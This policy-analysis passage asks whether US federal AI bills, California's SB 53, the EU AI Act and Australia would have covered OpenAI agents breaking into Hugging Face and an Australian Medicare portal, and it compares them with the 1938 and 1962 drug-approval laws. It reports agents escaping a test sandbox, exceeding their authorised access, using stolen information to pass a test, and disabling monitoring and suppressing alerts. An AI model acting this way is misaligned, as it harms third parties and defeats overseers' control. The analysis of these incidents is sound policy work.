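The government's best answer is that activity outside the sandbox was not part of the test. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. Excluding an attack on a third party because it began as a test would also defeat the bill's purpose. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to happen in a controlled environment, so a judge could reasonably rule either way.

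A second problem is the requirement that a covered company make its technology available to a third party and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI never offered anyone the research model, which ran most of the agents in the attack. On one reading, OpenAI qualifies through its public products and then owes duties for every large model it owns. On a narrower reading, the duties apply only to the technology it sells, which would exclude the research model.

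GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the remaining agents, was on sale, but its revenue might still not count. The bill requires revenue from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and if that phrase means one particular model, a newly launched model has none. The department could fix this by rule, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology each year. It cannot update the definition of a covered incident, so only Congress could remove the exclusion for testing.

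The 15-day deadline would have been too slow in any case. If it ran from the alert of 27 June, a report would have been due on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A deadline running from 20 July would have fallen two weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* reported that lawmakers cited the OpenAI incident as evidence that safety could not depend on voluntary commitments. The sponsors' general argument holds despite the bill's drafting problems. In *Reps. Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Moran said the aim was to make sure people can control the technology they build. But the hacks that Lieu called urgent in August were all failures that came to light during tests. If he wants the bill to cover them, he will have to rewrite the exclusion.

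### The American AI Security Act

Gottheimer and Lawler announced this bill on 18 September. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that Gottheimer introduced it that day, but MeriTalk dates the formal introduction to 10 November. The bill would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine powerful models before their first release and again after substantial changes. Developers would have to hand over the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

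The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30. To release the model, the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. For example, if a company submitted a model on 1 March and the NSA had not finished its review even with the extension, the company could release the model after 30 April.

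Release by default makes sense because an agency with no deadline can block a product by doing nothing. Officials have a reason to delay, since they tend to get more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they held up. But if the agency were understaffed, models would be released before it had finished reviewing them. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances for this work, though the NSA might not have enough specialists either.

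This bill contains the strongest power of the three, but it would have done little about the July incident, and less than either of the others. OpenAI had no plan to release the research model, so the NSA would never have received it. Reviewers would have seen GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch and might have noted its hacking skills. But they would have been assessing what a customer could do with the model, while the intrusion came from what the model did in OpenAI's own test.

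| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would it have covered the intrusion? | Probably, as a loss of control | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for testing and the research model's internal status | No |
| Would OpenAI have had to report it? | Probably, within 72 hours | Only if it was a covered incident, within 15 days | No |
| Could the government have stopped the model? | Yes, if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk | Only after finding that a covered incident had occurred | Not the research model; it could have held back GPT-5.6 Sol before release |
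| Place on the five-step scale | Reporting and audit duties, with emergency orders | Reporting duties, with emergency orders | Pre-deployment approval, weakened by release by default |
| Effect on self-governance | Constrains it | Constrains it | Ends it for release decisions, if the NSA meets its deadlines |

Other proposals are at an earlier stage or less closely related to the July incident. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which has no clauses to test. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act appears from its title to go beyond licensing, prohibiting future systems instead of supervising present ones. The ROOT CAUSE Act's title suggests that it deals with investigating incidents, the part of the July response that depended most on OpenAI's consent.

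### Pre-emption and Trahan's November revisions

The FRONTIER Act began as a bargain that paired federal oversight with limits on state law. Section 9 would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office named the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI.

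The pre-emption in the bill that Obernolte introduced would be permanent, but it covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, which would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Critics sometimes confuse the two. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a debate on 1 December, a Utah legislator attacked a three-year provision in the bill.

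On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its central change as "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the revision would also expand incident reporting and would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear whether the revision defines loss of control or covers escapes during tests.

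Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. A federal minimum would give the industry much less than it hoped for, because a company would still have to follow the strictest state's law. States could also fill gaps in the federal definition, for example by requiring a report on every escape from a sandbox. Disputes over when a state law is stricter could take the courts years to settle.

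### The case for lighter rules

Obernolte presents the original bill as restrained. He argued in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that Congress had to keep up with AI "without undermining American innovation". His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin stressed that the bill would reach only a handful of companies. The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, said at the December debate that conflicting state rules fall hardest on small businesses. This objection is weaker against frontier laws, since hardly any small businesses train models of this size.

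CCIA's chief economist also estimated that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

The July events offer a better argument for restraint. OpenAI went public the day after it learned that its agents were responsible, and it stopped the tests without being ordered to. A report due on 23 July and an emergency order against a test that had already ended would have added paperwork but little safety. The counterargument is that Congress should not design a law around the developer that came forward. Google, for example, confirmed its breaches only after a newspaper had reported them. The strongest part of the FRONTIER Act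 is its use of outside assessors, who might have asked about the missing monitors in May. OpenAI's good conduct in late July could not replace that scrutiny.

### Congress on 4 December and after January

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The current Congress ends in early January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then. Meanwhile, the year-end fight over technology has turned to chip exports, after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

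Democrats have not agreed on who will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee and then lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who has not given his view. The House has already sent the FRONTIER Act to its commerce and science committees and the American AI Security Act to its commerce and intelligence committees, while the Kill Switch Act would amend homeland security law. A new cross-party caucus on AI safety, co-chaired by Moran, plans to assess the causes of future incidents quickly and advise Congress, but it has no power to make developers cooperate.

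Trump's veto is the larger obstacle. In February his administration opposed a Republican's frontier safety bill in Utah, calling it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in June Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The FRONTIER Act's original pre-emption clause might have persuaded him to accept some oversight in return for a single national rule, but Trahan's revision removes most of that incentive.

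Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in both chambers. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Just to get a bill through the Senate, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Only a handful of House Republicans have sponsored any of these bills, and the most prominent of them, Obernolte, has yet to accept the new version of his own bill.

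## Rules outside Washington: California, Illinois, New York, the European Union and Australia

Congress had passed no frontier AI law when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but California and the European Union had binding rules in force. Illinois's governor had signed a similar law, SB 315, and New York had adopted the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. All four laws predate OpenAI's disclosure, so the incident could not have prompted them, but they can help show whether modest legal duties help when an accident happens. Australia had no such law, and in September it learned that OpenAI's agents had also broken into an Australian government website.

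### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. Wiener left both out of SB 53.

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that train models above the same computing threshold as the FRONTIER Act. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. As in the federal bill, they must publish a safety framework, follow it and justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The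 attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Safety frameworks are therefore no longer entirely voluntary in California, because a developer that ignores its own framework can end up in court. The developer still decides how strict the framework is. A California State Assembly analysis described the duty as one to "explain whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risks. The framework must address the risk of models getting around oversight during internal use, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did, but the law sets no minimum standard for handling it.

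Under SB 53, the dispute over whether OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered its research model becomes a legal question. If the framework covered the model and OpenAI left out the required safeguards, the company may have broken the law. If the framework didn't cover the model, OpenAI may well have complied. This gives developers an unfortunate incentive to promise less, since a narrower framework is easier to follow.

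### Whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers much the same four kinds of incident as the FRONTIER Act, but counts loss of control only if someone is killed or hurt.

| Reportable incident | Did the intrusion qualify? |
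|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, causing death or bodily injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophe, with the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model's deception of its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably not |

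*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI, says that only the deception clause could plausibly apply. It says the agents arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to pass the company's test with stolen information. But the agents might instead have been using every available means to finish a task, without trying to mislead anyone. The findings METR and Redwood published in August mostly support this second reading.

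KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law's exemption for tests expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, and the wording favours their reading because ExploitGym was not a test of deception. The same reasoning applies to the FRONTIER Act.

In their view, the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet because the intrusion did so little damage. A regulator could reply that hundreds of agents cooperating to take over a company's servers is good evidence of a growing risk. But Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. He spoke before OpenAI published its technical report, so he had only part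 of the evidence.

A report would have added little. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its deadline to report was 4 August, two weeks after it disclosed the incident publicly. The form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public would not have seen it.

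Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer must know that an event shows greater catastrophic risk before it has to report, but officials need the report to find that out. They propose requiring developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards, even when nobody is hurt, and giving officials power to investigate. The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrower scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That defence is reasonable for stolen passwords and ordinary break-ins, but weaker for a model that attacks another company on its own, which happens far less often and is much closer to the risks that SB 53 was written to address.

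New York and Illinois would have reached the same result, because they define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, which adds to California's model, as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. But Arnold and Llerena warn that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal models, so a worrying finding could stay within a state agency that has little power to act on it.

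A later discovery at OpenAI fits the deception clause better than the July intrusion does. In October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If these agents were doing ordinary work, the exemption for tests would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

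### California after the intrusion

OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 on 21 August, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before (Fortune, 2026). Its proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That requirement would have covered the tests that OpenAI had left unmonitored.

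An expert told Fortune that the proposal might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI had already decided to pay for wider monitoring, and a legal duty would make its rivals pay too. The proposal could still be useful even if it was self-interested. But although OpenAI was asking for a stricter duty, the proposal would not have let the state stop a test, so the company would still have decided whether to continue one.

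In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers behind the New York and Illinois laws also responded, asking developers to voluntarily negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside verification. They insisted that this would not replace legislation and explained that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

Newsom signed two more AI laws after the disclosure, SB 813 and AB 1405. Legislators had introduced both in February 2025, about 17 months before the intrusion, so the intrusion did not inspire either. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some legal protection. AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on their conduct. Neither bill, in that form, would have given the state power to block a model. It is unclear whether the July events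 changed either bill's text or won it any votes.

In California, the clearest effect of the intrusion was a lawsuit that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to businesses of all kinds. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it tested its models. He also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed enclosure without proper oversight. This argument is essentially a legal version of the premise that the developer controlled the cause of the accident.

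The complaint adds that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes these as incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major developer had found. No court has ruled on the claims.

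The fines may be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total. They could owe much more if the judge counted violations differently, for example by each misleading statement. More importantly, Bonta also wants the court to take away profits from the alleged misconduct and order OpenAI to change its practices. Such an order could apply to the testing of unreleased models, which would be hard to cover under most of the federal bills. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the state would have to win first.

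The suit may also bring out evidence that SB 53 did not. Bonta had served a subpoena in September, and he complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) justified it by alleging a "complete lack of oversight" at the company. Both states relied on general legal powers, which a legislature doesn't need to update whenever AI changes.

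California had a strong financial reason to leave OpenAI alone. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, so the accident evidently had some political effect, though it led to a lawsuit rather than a licensing law.

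### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a public authority more control over frontier models than any of the state laws. Since August 2025, companies that sell the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce the large-scale risks these models create. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

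A developer must notify the Commission when a model reaches a set level of computing power, but it doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model. The Commission's power to withdraw a model after release is broader than an emergency order because it doesn't require a finding of imminent danger. On the strict reading of its definition, self-governance ended in the EU that day. This was twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure, but legislators had set the date two years earlier.

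The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. It defines these as incidents that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Nobody died at Hugging Face, so the Commission would probably have to argue that the damage to the company's systems was serious harm to property.

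The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, fits the case better. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI signed the code in 2025. If the duty applied and OpenAI became aware of its models' role on 20 July, its report was due on 25 July, ten days earlier than under California's law. OpenAI had made the incident public by then.

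It is less certain that the Act covered the models at all, because it exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption probably applies to the unreleased research model. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so the exemption probably would not apply to OpenAI's use of it if the company also offered it in the EU. The duty to report would then depend on GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part.

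It is unclear whether the Commission had used any of its new powers in response to the July incident by 4 December. Even if it imposes no penalty, its inquiries could help other governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so American officials might learn from the Commission what their own laws do not require OpenAI to tell them.

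### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began with a request to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards tried to get non-public data from a health research institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

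This is a clearer example of a model-caused accident than the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not asked the agent to hack anything. It also weakens the argument that July's events were specific to a hacking test. But safeguards had been removed, so the case does not show that a public model would have done the same.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face intrusion, and had documented it internally by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the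 breach later that month.

A reporting law might have shortened part of this delay. A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email, and a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. Neither deadline would have helped during the nearly eight weeks in which OpenAI did not know about the breach. To close that gap, a law would have to require developers to monitor their models. The government would also need someone ready to read the reports.

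Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before the breach became public. At its hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner, but had wanted to understand the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving misaligned agents. Sam Altman declined to attend the hearing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

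Kwon's account supports both sides of the argument over self-governance. OpenAI searched its own records, found a breach the victim had missed and reported it, although it had no specific legal duty to. It was spending more than $500,000 a day on the wider review. But it chose when to tell the victim and whom to contact, and a government had no way to check what else it had found. Kwon said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting rule.

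The committee sent its early advice to Albanese on 12 October. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. The committee also recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. A company that refused could still train its models elsewhere, and the reported advice did not include a power to reject a model after seeing it.

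By December the breach had led to an Australian government taskforce and a rapid review, but no new law. Information Age expects the Labor government to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 and says the breach gave it "more fuel", which suggests ministers were already considering a bill. Australians were also wary of AI before the breach. In an August survey reported by The Straits Times, 44% saw it as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. The government had less reason than California's to protect OpenAI, although it does want American AI companies to invest in Australia.

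### Where each regime falls on the scale

On the evidence available by 4 December, no regime in the table can block a frontier model before release. The EU comes closest because it can order a model off the market after release.

| Regime | Date | Place on the five-step scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024; the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 | Reporting duties, with a power to restrict or withdraw models that is broader than an emergency order |
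| California, SB 53 | Signed in September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Reporting duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Adopted in 2025; takes effect in January 2027 | Reporting duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in 2026, before the July disclosure | Reporting and audit duties |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Introduced in February 2025; signed after the disclosure | As introduced, support for outside assessment, without a power to stop a model |
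| Australia | Committee advice in October 2026; legislation expected in 2027 | Nothing binding yet; the committee's main proposals would create reporting and audit duties |

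## Drug poisonings of 1937 and 1961: accidents that brought approval before sale

American drug regulators can keep a product off the market until they have cleared it, a power that the AI laws described so far lack. Congress gave them this power in two stages, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine had poisoned patients or their unborn children. Drug law is therefore the clearest precedent for an accident ending self-governance.

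### The law before 1937

Under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, federal officials could act against a drug only if it was adulterated or misbranded. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill that replaced the Act, explained in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* that a medicine with a private formula had to meet only its maker's own standard. If it met that standard and its label was not false, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not stop its sale, however lethal it was.

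Drug makers had to list only a few ingredients on the label, mainly alcohol and narcotics. They did not have to test a new drug for safety or tell the government about it before selling it. So the companies judged the safety of their own products, and the FDA looked for violations once they were on sale.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide was a new treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as tablets and powder. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an article in the FDA's magazine, traces the liquid version to June 1937, when a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted one. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but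 not its toxicity. A few animal tests would have revealed the danger, as would a search of the medical journals, which had already linked the solvent to kidney failure. In early September Massengill began sending out 633 shipments.

On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported several deaths to the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the AMA issued warnings through newspapers and radio. Massengill had telegraphed more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not told them it could kill. The FDA insisted on a stronger message and put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had distributed.

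Those six gallons killed more than 100 people. Cavers, writing soon after the event, put the toll at 73 or more, perhaps over 90. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* counts 71 adults and 34 children. AIHP, a pharmacy history institute, says the poisoning put more than 300 people in hospital.

The FDA could seize the product only because of its name. "Elixir" properly meant a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so it was misbranded. Ballentine notes that the agency would have had no legal basis for the recall if Massengill had called it a "solution". According to EBSCO's *Prescription Elixir Causes More than One Hundred Deaths*, the company paid a fine of $26,000, or about $250 per death.

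The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, said he regretted the deaths but that his company could not have foreseen them and had made no error in manufacture. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part," he said. He was largely right about the law, which did not require the tests his company had skipped. But the deaths were foreseeable, because evidence of the solvent's danger had already been published.

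### The stalled bill and the 1938 Act

In June 1933, Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced a bill, drafted mostly by FDA officials, to replace the 1906 Act. It covered food, cosmetics and advertising as well as drugs, so several industries opposed it. Makers of patent medicines objected to wide seizures of their products, apple growers to limits on pesticide residue, and publishers to anything that might reduce their advertising sales. The House and Senate each passed a version, but the bill failed in June 1936 because of a dispute over which agency should police advertising. The Senate passed another version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the elixir went on sale.

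None of these versions would have made companies prove a drug was safe before selling it. Cavers thought a licensing system would protect consumers much better, but Congress would never have accepted one. The bills would instead have banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed. Cavers concluded the disaster might well have happened even under such a law, although the FDA would have had a proper reason to seize the elixir.

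After the deaths, Copeland introduced a short separate bill. It required the Secretary of Agriculture to approve a drug as "not unsafe" before a company could ship it across state lines, unless experts generally recognised the drug as safe. Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a similar but fuller bill in the House, and Congress put a version of it into the main Act, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938. Most of the Act took effect a year later, but the section on new drugs applied at once.

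That section was weaker than Copeland's proposal. A company had to file an application with full reports of its safety tests, the drug's composition, its manufacturing methods, and samples of the drug and its label. The Secretary could refuse the application after a hearing if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, or if the manufacturing was unreliable. If the Secretary did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect and the company could start selling. He could extend this period to 180 days from filing by giving notice, and could suspend an application later if new evidence showed that the drug was unsafe.

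Suppose the 1938 Act had been in force a year earlier and Massengill had applied on 1 July 1937. If the government hadn't responded, Massengill could have started selling the drug on 30 August, about when it actually did. If officials had wanted more time, they could have delayed the sale until 28 December and refused the application before then. The American AI Security Act would also allow a release to go ahead by default if the government didn't respond.

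The default was less dangerous than it looks, because the company had to produce safety tests before the 60 days began. Massengill would have had to test its elixir on animals, which would have died. Much of the protection therefore came from requiring companies to gather evidence, and would have worked to some extent even if officials were slow to review it.

### How far the deaths explain the law

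*Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*, a medical history article, gives the popular account, in which Congress passed the Act in response to deaths from the elixir. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) examines this kind of "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event stirs public opinion and politicians respond with regulation. The narrative competes with the theory of regulatory capture, in which industries shape the rules for their own benefit. Carpenter and Sin used the 1938 Act as their case, drawing on Copeland's papers, the archives of the FDA and the American Medical Association, and the records of congressional committees and hearings.

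According to a review by a former FDA employee in the magazine Asterisk, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in a 2010 history of the FDA that the agency and its allies in Congress were the main force behind the law, because they shaped how the public understood the crisis. The FDA had wanted the power to approve drugs for some time. The deaths received limited coverage at first, partly because most victims were African-American men, whom the press largely ignored. Public sympathy grew after a report, written with help from the Department of Agriculture, drew attention to the death of a young white girl.

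Cavers's account supports much of this. He wrote that even before the deaths there was "seldom reason to doubt that some new law would be passed". He also found that the public knew little about the bill throughout its five years in Congress. As far as he could tell, the *New York Times* had put it on the front page only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

Officials and campaigners had kept the bill alive in the meantime. The FDA could not legally spend public money on lobbying, so it assembled an exhibition of harmful and deceptive products that it could not act against under the old law. A columnist named it the "Chamber of Horrors". National women's organisations pressed for the strongest bill they could get and kept campaigning when Copeland made concessions. A best-selling 1933 book, *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, had made the old law's weaknesses more widely known.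 One of its authors then attacked Copeland's bill as inadequate, so campaigners were not united behind it.

But Cavers also called the deaths "directly responsible" for the section on new drugs, and the sequence of events supports him. The drafters had left the requirement out in 1933 as impracticable, yet it passed the Senate without debate in May 1938, after the deaths. Cavers had worked on the original bill and admitted to being "a biased judge", but that bias would more likely lead him to credit the drafters than the accident.

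The deaths had much less influence on the rest of the Act. In March 1938, five months after the recall, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, a serious defeat for the FDA's supporters. That spring the apple growers won a clause in the House that would have made it easy to block the government's rules in court. The Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act than accept it, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften the clause. Public anger strong enough to carry the whole law should have been enough to defeat the growers' clause in the House. The evidence suggests only that the accident put approval on the agenda and may have hastened a law that was likely to pass in some form anyway.

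### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Companies sold the sedative thalidomide widely in Europe and Australia in the late 1950s. In 1961 doctors linked it to severe birth defects in children whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy, and its German maker withdrew it that November. The Cato Institute (2024) says it harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia.

The United States largely escaped the thalidomide poisonings because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, declined to approve the drug. Under the 1938 Act, an application took effect automatically if the agency failed to object in time, so the law kept thalidomide off the market only because she kept objecting.

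Meanwhile, Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was holding hearings on drug reform, and a bill the FDA had helped draft was failing in Congress. In July 1962 the *Washington Post* published a story calling Kelsey a heroine. Kefauver's subcommittee had leaked the details to the reporter, and Carpenter considers the timing deliberate. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and Congress passed the amendments by October.

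Under the amendments, a drug could no longer go on sale by default. A company had to wait for the FDA to approve it, and had to show that it worked, not only that it was safe. The agency also gained control over clinical research. Carpenter (2007) writes in *Reputation and Power*, a draft introduction to his history of the agency, that no company can sell a prescription drug in the United States unless the FDA has explicitly declared it "safe and effective". He notes that very few agencies can keep a product from entering a market at all.

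| Law | What a company had to show before selling a new drug | If the agency did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 Act | Nothing | The company could sell |
| 1938 Act | That the drug was safe | The company could sell after 60 days |
| 1962 amendments | That the drug was safe and effective | The company could not sell |

The Cato Institute argues that the 1962 law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster, and that it has caused deaths since by reducing the number of useful drugs. The first point is mostly fair. The 1938 Act had already kept the drug out of American pharmacies, and proof that a sedative works does not show that it is safe in pregnancy. But by ending release by default, the 1962 law did guard against an official who was less careful or had too many files. The second point is harder to settle. The former FDA employee writing in Asterisk gives a qualified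 yes on whether long reviews have delayed treatments, but adds that the agency has been the fastest in the world in recent years, after fees from drug companies paid for more staff.

The thalidomide disaster therefore helped to pass a bill whose main requirement had little to do with what had gone wrong. This supports Carpenter's view, because the people who already had a bill decided what lesson Congress would draw from it.

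### Conditions in 1937 and 1962

Inspectors identified the elixir's victims through prescriptions and shipping records. One mother wrote to Roosevelt about her daughter's death and asked him to stop such sales. Most of thalidomide's victims lived abroad, and in 1962 the American press focused on Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who had kept the drug off the US market.

Nobody seriously disputed the cause either. A laboratory had found the poison within days, and Samuel Massengill denied responsibility for the deaths but offered no other explanation. He also could not blame the patients, who had taken the medicine as their doctors prescribed.

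Victims and a known cause were not enough to produce an approval rule. In 1937 the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, reminded the public that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years and still was. Those injuries had not led to such a rule, although Copeland's bill was available for much of that time. The elixir may have had more effect because its victims died within a few weeks of each other, from one company's product.

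In both years, Congress also had a bill ready. Copeland and Chapman could add a few pages on new drugs to a measure that committees had argued over since 1933. Kefauver's bill was mostly drafted and mainly lacked votes.

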